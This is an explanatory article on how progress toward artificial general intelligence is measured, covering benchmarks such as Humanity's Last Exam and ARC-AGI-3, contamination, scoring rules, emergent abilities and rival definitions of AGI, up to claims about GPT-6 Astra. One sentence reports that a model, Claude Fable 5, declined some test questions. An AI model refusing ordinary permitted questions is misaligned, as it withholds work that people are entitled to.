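# Measuring Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence: Choosing, Testing and Using Progress Markers

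## What a progress marker is and who needs one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. Like most adults, it could move from a tax return to a chemistry problem to an awkward conversation, and it could learn new kinds of work. Researchers disagree about what exactly would count as AGI. They also disagree about how close current systems are, partly because they look at different evidence.

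A progress marker is an observable result that someone takes as evidence of how far a system or the field has come toward AGI. Exam scores, mathematical proofs, and the longest software job a system finishes on its own can all serve as markers. Nobody can observe closeness to AGI directly, so every marker depends on an argument that links the result to AGI, and that argument can be wrong even when the result is sound.

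### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Mark Gubrud (1997) asked what would happen to the balance between great powers once factories and armies could run themselves. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious.

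The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to cause controversy, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts it in 2001. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard about it only some years later.

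The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, focuses on learning, whereas Gubrud's focuses on replacing people at work. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, including problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Present-day markers still differ in this way, with some tracking the jobs a system can do and others tracking how it handles something unfamiliar.

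Researchers took up the new name because they were unhappy with their field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that many of them thought AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more modest goals. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, since no real system will ever be good at everything.

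### Why "are we getting close?" became a practical question

For a decade or more, very little depended on knowing how close AGI was. Gubrud thought it might come in the first few decades of the 21st century, and nobody would have lost money if that guess was wrong. But the term has since steered trillions of dollars of investment, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Its meaning has also shifted, so that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago. Governments have written the term into strategies and policies, and Mitchell worries that a policy will apply to different systems depending on which definition its readers have in mind.

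So several kinds of people now need an answer, and they do not all need the same one.

A developer choosing what to build next needs to know what the current system fails at, why it fails, and whether last month's change helped. The word "AGI" hardly matters for that choice, which calls for narrow tests that isolate one ability and respond to small improvements. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate mental abilities help explain failures and guide improvements, while trials on the actual work a system will do are better for deciding whether to deploy it and predicting its economic effects.

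Funders and governments have to judge the whole field. They care little which company's system produced a result, but they need results that are comparable between companies and from year to year. Governments are not in a strong position to demand such results. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the US review of new models before release was voluntary and Europe had no pre-release check when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

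A journalist, a regulator or a court may also have to judge a claim that AGI has arrived, which requires a yes or no about one named system on one date. Someone interpreting a contract might once have had to do the same. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* notes that a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract by the time OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026.

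A marker that serves one of these people well can mislead another. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it is excellent evidence for a government trying to see what the field can do. But it can mislead someone judging whether Astra is AGI, whether or not the proof holds, because by OpenAI's account a different and more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the general point that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. A developer learns little about what to fix from a single success.

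### Arrival and partial progress

Some proposed tests are arrival tests, which show only whether a machine has reached the goal. The best known is probably the coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Suppose one robot cannot get through the front door, while another finds the kitchen, fills the coffee maker and then drops the pot. Both fail, and a funder who saw only those results could not tell that one of the robots had nearly succeeded. An arrival test can reliably identify success and still give no information about progress before the first pass, even if that takes twenty years.

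A measure of partial progress has the harder task of ranking systems that all fall short of AGI, and it doesn't determine whether a system has reached AGI. Someone can score 74% on an exam without being 74% of the way to any goal, and a perfect score might only show that the exam was too narrow. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, warns that even a near-perfect result on its latest test would not prove that a system is AGI.

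Burnell and colleagues divide human thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If the target definition demands human breadth, a judge can reject a claim that AGI has arrived on the basis of a single clear gap. High scores, however, cannot confirm the claim while any required ability remains untested, and AGI Society found several such abilities in Astra's case.

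### The basic terms of testing

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks and a scoring rule, both kept fixed so that people can compare systems. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, is a typical example.

A benchmark score means little without a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of group matters because a system's answers on a graduate chemistry exam could look brilliant compared with that sample's but poor compared with chemists'.

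*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. If a developer trains a model on web pages that include last year's exam and its answer key, the model can score well on that exam from memory. The usual defence is a *held-out test*, whose items the testers keep from the system and its developers. A system that does well on the public questions and much worse on comparable private ones has probably memorised some of the public answers.

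The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, including its memory, tools and instructions, and it can greatly change the model's score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues think testing the model alone is becoming impractical, since companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They would test the whole system, and they accept the odd consequence that a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets better software, like a person given a calculator. Scoring rules also affect results. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some test questions, and that its standing fell significantly where testers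 counted those refusals as failures.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A logic puzzle written in very dense prose may mostly measure reading. Mitchell's example is the bar exam. We can reasonably assume that a person who passes it has a range of other abilities, but a machine with the same score may have none of them, so the exam can be a fair test of people but a poor test of machines.

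*Test reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, with nothing changed, then a five-point lead over a rival is not good evidence that the model is better. A test can be highly reliable even when the model does badly, as when it fails the same 90 problems every time. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary widely between runs, especially on complex tasks with many steps.

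Finally, a test has reached *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74%

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder exam created because MMLU had become saturated. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly a thousand contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question is about the tendons that attach to a small bone in hummingbirds, and another is about the syllables of a Hebrew psalm. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and sent it to expert reviewers only if the models failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this first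 test.

The best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. In November 2026, less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

That rise may overstate real progress. Phan and colleagues say the starting score was low partly by design, because they had removed questions that models could already answer. Taking 8% as the share of expert knowledge that AI had in early 2025 would have badly underestimated it. Scores that low are also mostly noise. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so blind guessing could earn nearly 5%, and Phan and colleagues caution against reading anything into small changes near zero.

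The 74.2% score also involved tools, unlike the earlier one, but tools seem to account for only a small part of the rise. A page of notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, like the exam itself, gives two results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview: 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools add about eight points, most of the 66-point rise remains. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the questions have been public since the exam came out. Phan and colleagues kept back a private set for this reason. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with web access, it also blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there.

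The exam is not yet saturated. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, 17 points below Fable 5.2, so the exam still separates leading systems. But scores have covered most of its range in under two years, and the remaining 26 points probably overstate the room left, since experts dispute some of the official answers. Phan and colleagues thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not, on its own, suggest AGI. When scores flatten near the top, a funder who watches only this exam could easily mistake its lack of harder questions for a stall in AI progress.

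Anyone who wants to measure progress toward AGI better first has to settle whether partial progress is measurable at all and which end point to measure it against. The next step is to choose markers from mental abilities, development and social functioning, learning, and paid work. It makes sense to convert scores into a distance from AGI or an arrival date, check that the markers are still valid, and act on them only after those steps.

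## Can partial progress toward AGI be measured at all?

There is a serious argument that partial progress toward AGI can't be measured. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, started from a frustration that AGI researchers shared despite a 2009 workshop meant to produce a roadmap for the field. Researchers could name plausible tests for human-level AGI, such as a robot earning a university degree the way a human student does, but nobody knew how to tell whether a system was 25%, 50% or 75% of the way there.

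People had proposed many intermediate tests, including the coffee test, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each test, some researchers thought that only a system well advanced toward AGI could pass, while others expected that a special-purpose program could. The only way to learn who was right was for many people to work hard on the test for a long time.

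### The argument from missing parts

Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that the difficulty lies in general intelligence itself. They start from *cognitive synergy*, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on many components that help one another, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In their example, a system with all ten of its critical components has human-level intelligence, with eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything. They don't believe in a literal list of ten, and they expect there are many routes to AGI, some of which might need only seven components. But they think removing a couple of components would do similar damage on any of these routes.

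This would only mean that scores stay low for a long time. A stronger assumption, which Goertzel and Wigmore call *tricky cognitive synergy*, causes the real problem. They suppose that for any six of the ten components and any single task, someone could write a much simpler program that does the task much better than the six components do. One reason is that parts which must cooperate with many others may be harder to build than parts that work alone, and may have to be more complicated. This fitted their experience with OpenCog, an AGI project they worked on, where preparing a process to work closely with others usually took more effort than preparing a similar one to run by itself.

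If this is right, any intermediate test will rank the special-purpose program above the unfinished general system. A funder who relies on such tests will keep backing the wrong design until the general system is nearly complete.

Goertzel and Wigmore therefore advise that an AGI developer "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two thirds of a human brain may not be much use, and the same could be true of two thirds of an AGI. This advice is awkward because a project that is two thirds finished would look the same from outside as one making no progress, and because they were building such a system themselves. They knew how it might sound, and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test and would celebrate if anyone found one. They also admitted that they had proved nothing.

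### A toy model with ten components

Part of the problem comes just from needing many components. If a task needs ten components that each work with probability *p* on any attempt and fail independently, the whole system succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate of each component | Success rate of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
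| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When the success rate of each component rises from 80% to 99%, the success rate of the whole system rises from 11% to 90%, so progress that looks steady in component tests looks like a breakthrough to someone who tests only the whole system. When every component works half the time, the system completes about one task in a thousand, and a test with 100 tasks would probably record no successes. Improving every component by one percentage point at that stage adds about 0.02 points to the overall success rate, compared with more than six points when the components are at 95%.

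In this model, a special-purpose program that succeeds at the task half the time outperforms the general system until each of the general system's components is about 93% reliable.

Averaging the scores of the components can also mislead. Nine components at 0.99 and one at 0.20 average 0.91, but the system succeeds only 18% of the time. A system with ten components all at 0.91 would succeed 39% of the time. So anyone who tests the components should report the lowest score as well as the average.

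In this model, someone who knows what the parts are can measure progress perfectly. Goertzel accepted something similar in the discussion under the essay, saying that a developer who works within a particular approach can measure progress as long as the approach is sound. It is hard to find a measure that relies only on what a system can do, without knowledge of its insides or faith in the theory behind it, and governments and most funders need that kind of measure. The toy model is also a more favorable case than Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis, since it assumes that components which work separately will still work when connected.

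### The replies in 2011

Russell Wallace, on an AGI mailing list, thought the only fairly reliable measure would be a compound test made of many different tasks, because AGI means performing well at a wide range of them and no single test would be very informative. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tasks were weighted. He also pointed out to another commenter that if you average scores on narrow tasks, a collection of specialised programs will match or beat an AGI until the AGI is rather advanced.

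Richard Loosemore cared about how a system had acquired its skills. A machine that passed the coffee test would interest him only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel thought developers could game this requirement too, by programming in the finished skill and having the machine reveal it gradually. Loosemore had already conceded that his idea was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous.

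Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, recognised the problem from brain-injured patients. Tests can show quite reliably that a patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on several mental processes, and it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged. Neuropsychologists would like simpler tasks that isolate one process, but simpler tasks are also easier for narrow AI.

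Goertzel's best suggestion was to give systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, followed by steady progress. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

Goertzel also saw no reason to expect scores on different tasks to correlate in machines, a claim that researchers can now check. He reasoned that IQ tests work for people because someone who is good at verbal analogies tends to have other useful abilities too, whereas the programs that could solve analogies in 2011 had no other useful abilities.

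### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers could test these ideas on language models, because developers train the same basic design at many sizes. If synergy matters, small models should fail almost completely at some tasks, and performance on those tasks should rise suddenly as models get larger.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported dozens of cases that looked like this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

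One of their examples directly supports Goertzel and Wigmore's advice. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's much larger PaLM later did better than guessing without that change, so GPT-3's flat score had been misleading evidence against the design.

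Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Their explanation uses the same formula as the toy model. Language models write in tokens, or short chunks of text. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the probability that it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly *p* to the power *L*. If only perfect answers count, the score therefore stays near zero for a long time as *p* rises and then climbs steeply, whereas counting the wrong tokens shows gradual improvement.

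They checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted errors instead of perfect answers. When they counted only perfect answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice.

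This was good news for anyone trying to measure partial progress, because a flat score could hide real improvement that a better test would pick up. But the jump in usefulness can still be real, because a bookkeeper can't use a sum with one wrong digit, even if it's closer to the right answer than last year's.

The scoring rule also doesn't explain everything. Wei and colleagues had already found this explanation incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no half-right answers for a strict rule to mark wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checked the explanation more directly on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer instead of right-or-wrong marking. Performance still had a tipping point once the model's general skill at predicting text passed a certain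 level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training at each model size from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, and the clusters remained when the researchers used a gradual measure of error. No model below a certain size succeeded, but the share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly as the models got bigger. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so their graph jumps when one model lands in the failing cluster and the next, slightly larger, lands in the successful one. That jump reflects a real difference between the two models, even though the probability of success changes gradually with size.

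*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when this happens. The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. To continue a repeated sequence of numbers, a model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and another that copied. The probability of a correct answer stayed very low during training, then rose sharply as the heads learned their patterns. When the researchers transplanted the learned patterns into a copy of the model from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early.

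This is cognitive synergy on a small scale, with two parts that do nothing useful until both are in place. The models were also small, with at most 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't establish that anything similar holds for general intelligence as a whole. A broad exam draws on many such skills, and if models acquire them at different times, the average score can rise smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly. A government that follows the average would then get a usable trend but little warning of which skill comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

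### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Goertzel's claim about analogies concerns a different kind of evidence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explains this. Such a factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). If Goertzel was right about machines, the figure for AI models should be low.

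The correlation between language models' scores on different benchmarks is high. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, using a wider but less complete set of test results. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which falls only to 0.68 when the two belong to different categories, such as maths and coding. This agreement lets Epoch AI combine 41 benchmarks into one index.

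Benchmark scores agree partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation before the subtraction and still explained 77% afterward.

Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later group contains just four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm anything. When he adds models to the sample one at a time instead of splitting them by period, the factor always explains more than 90% of the variation.

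The best evidence comes from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 openly available models using their answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. It found a strong general factor that rises with model size, and this relationship held up well across models from different contributors. It also found abilities specific to particular benchmarks, some of which were negatively related to each other. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on a test of instruction-following, but tended to do worse at "soft" reasoning about stories once the researchers had adjusted for general ability.

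Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models again by the general factor alone. About 90% of the models in the top tenth of the original leaderboard stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. So a combined score can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to rank the leaders.

Researchers sometimes find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

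A more basic limit, and an important one for AGI, is that these methods analyze only differences between models. If every model lacks some ability, they all fail the tests for it, so that ability adds nothing to the variation. One factor could therefore explain 99% of the differences between models even if they all lacked the same critical component.

Haznitrama and colleagues illustrate what a single score can hide. They adapted tests from neuropsychology, including one in which the player searches boxes for hidden objects and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. People found it harder when they had to remember their moves, and scored about 98% when they had a record of them, though these scores are rough because only 11 people took the test. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one version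 rose from 63% to 99% when it got a text description alongside the picture, even though the text contained no new information. Across the ten models, overall results on the neuropsychological tests still had a correlation of 0.86 with results on ordinary benchmarks, so the ranking looked sensible even though it didn't show that some models couldn't keep track of a few boxes.

### Which premises survive

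Partial progress is measurable for language models, at least in that we can rank them roughly and see the field improve. That is much more than Goertzel and Wigmore expected. None of these results shows what percentage of the distance to AGI has been covered.

Current models have obvious gaps and still answer most of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so the premise that an incomplete system can hardly do anything has turned out to be false. Removing something important doesn't necessarily make them useless either. GPT-6 Astra kept well over half of its ARC-AGI-3 score without the harness that preserved its reasoning, while the ten-component picture would suggest a score near zero.

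The premise that a simpler special-purpose program always wins has also failed, at least for language. Epoch AI recounts how models trained to predict the next token of fairly unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. The premise once looked right because systems like DeepMind's AlphaGo were superhuman at one task and useless for anything else. The argument against intermediate tests depended mostly on this premise, since such tests reward the wrong designs only if narrow programs keep winning them.

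It probably failed because of how developers build these systems. Goertzel and Wigmore pictured engineers making each component and then doing the extra work of fitting it to the others. Training, rather than an engineer, produced the two attention heads that Baherwani and colleagues studied and the connection between them.

Parts must still work together, both inside small models and in any long job where one failed step ruins the result. The toy model is still a good warning for such jobs. A system that scores near zero may be close to working, and one that scores 95% on every part may score 60% on the whole.

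The grab-bag objection also still applies in a new form. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it makes a model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that developers work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. A model of the contingent kind is a grab-bag in a single system, and we could infer little from its scores about how it would do on tasks that no developer has worked on.

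Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much weaker factor. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on this factor as good at acting on a computer but less good at vision and advanced maths. A better check would be to see whether scores on an unusual test that models haven't trained on follow the general factor. This is close to Goertzel's proposal of unannounced tasks, and it has become harder to do since 2011 because outsiders don't know what models were trained on and so can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them.

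## Choosing the end point and the rule for reaching it

Researchers can rank language models and track the field's improvement without defining AGI, but they need a definition to say how far a system still has to go. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that "we don't know what we want", which leaves the field with no roadmap to AGI and no reliable way to recognise it. So the first decision is which target definition to use, meaning a written statement of what counts as AGI that is precise enough for a judge to apply.

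### What a definition has to settle

Most one-sentence definitions leave at least some of these points open:

- Which people to compare the machine with. Most adults couldn't draft a contract or repair a gearbox, so matching an average adult is much easier than matching the professionals in every trade.
- How broad the range of tasks is, and how many of them the machine may fail.
- Whether physical work counts. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could grease a car and have a fight as well as read Shakespeare, according to Scientific American. Many later definitions cover only mental work.
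- What success rate to require. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that the model can work alone for about 12 hours if succeeding half the time is good enough, but only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.
- What resources the machine may use. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet first, or use vast computing power on a simple question.
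- Whether one system must do everything, or a company may count what its different models can do between them.
- Who judges, and what evidence they need to see.

### Six end points compared

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the *employment test* in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The test needs no theory of intelligence, because employers already know what acceptable work looks like. It also covers the work of cleaners and electricians, which most later definitions leave out.

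But a thousand special-purpose machines could raise the fraction, so the fraction alone can't show whether researchers have built the general systems Nilsson wanted, which could learn any job as a new employee does. Anyone who uses the fraction should also freeze the list of jobs at some date. Otherwise the fraction could fall as machines improve, because people would move into work that machines can't yet do.

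OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully describes the event governments and workers have most reason to prepare for, and "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps a person work faster. But it does not specify whether "most" is measured by pay or by headcount. In an economy with four office workers who earn $100,000 each and six builders and carers who earn $40,000 each, software that outperformed all four office workers would cover 62.5% of the work by pay but only 40% by headcount.

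The definition also changes when people repeat it. Fortune (2025) gives it as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better, which excludes manual work such as building and only requires systems to match humans. The Next Web (2026) gives it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces the single end point with a grid. One axis is how well a system performs, and the other is whether it performs that well on a narrow set of tasks or on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

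| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
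| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The best argument for the grid is that level and generality are separate. In Musser's example, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The grid can describe both without calling either one AGI or a failure. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. It is demanding because "skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system's translations have to match those of the median translator. But the grid doesn't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, so two judges could place the same model on different rows.

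*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the end point at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%. This standard is appealing because it is fixed, gives a numerical score, and is set at a level that real people reach. But a well-educated adult can't do most jobs without training, so a system could score 100% and still fail the employment test.

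François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. With enough training data, a developer can get a high score on almost any known task, but such a score doesn't count as intelligence under this definition. The definition also covers tasks that nobody has thought to list. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies it by counting how many actions a system needs in an unfamiliar environment. Chollet's definition doesn't by itself set an end point, because it doesn't specify how efficiently a system has to learn, or over what range of tasks.

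The last proposal is a list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. AGI Society reports that the two men would take success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Four of the tasks are following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Three more are writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are producing Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries.

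A sceptic and an optimist agreed on this list in advance, which is rare, and a judge could apply most of it without a theory of mind. But the pass mark is strange, because only seven of the tasks are below prize level. To pass, a system has to do at least one thing that almost no human can do, so a machine that matched an ordinary adult in every respect would fail.

| End point | People compared with | Physical work | Rule for passing |
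|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Those who do each job for pay | Yes | Acceptable work in the jobs people ordinarily do |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Unclear | Better than people at most economically valuable work |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Adults skilled at each task | No | At least the median, on most of a wide range of tasks |
| Well-educated adult | One well-educated adult | No | 100% on a set of cognitive tests |
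| Efficient learning | People new to the same task | Not required | None fixed |
| Marcus and Brundage | From filmgoers to Nobel laureates | No | Eight of ten tasks |

None of the six includes a required success rate for repeated attempts at the same task, so anyone who adopts one has to add it. Which one to adopt depends on the decision it will inform. A labour ministry should probably start from Nilsson's job-based test, and a developer who wants to know whether a new design learns better should start from Chollet's idea. A court would be safest with something like the Marcus and Brundage list, because the court could check most of the items by examining what a system had produced.

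### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman telling reporters that if people came to put a date on the arrival of AGI, "it might be about this model". He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman was vaguer about which model it was, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and admitted that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. The closest thing to a criterion in the interview was that the system can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs, whatever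 kind of memory it has.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as adding in the same post that another 400,000 GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, were coming online next. Huang and Nvidia had earlier defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional exams across many fields. TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang had already made an AGI claim in March, citing the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent.

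AGI Society noted that neither man's statement gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It said first that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. For two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Relying on earlier models is reasonable if newer ones keep their abilities, but it doesn't test Astra.

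Astra meets the least demanding definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Astra easily meets that standard. It also belongs at least on the "Emerging" row of the DeepMind grid, where ChatGPT already was in 2023.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of efficient learning, but that the people who run the test don't claim this makes Astra AGI.

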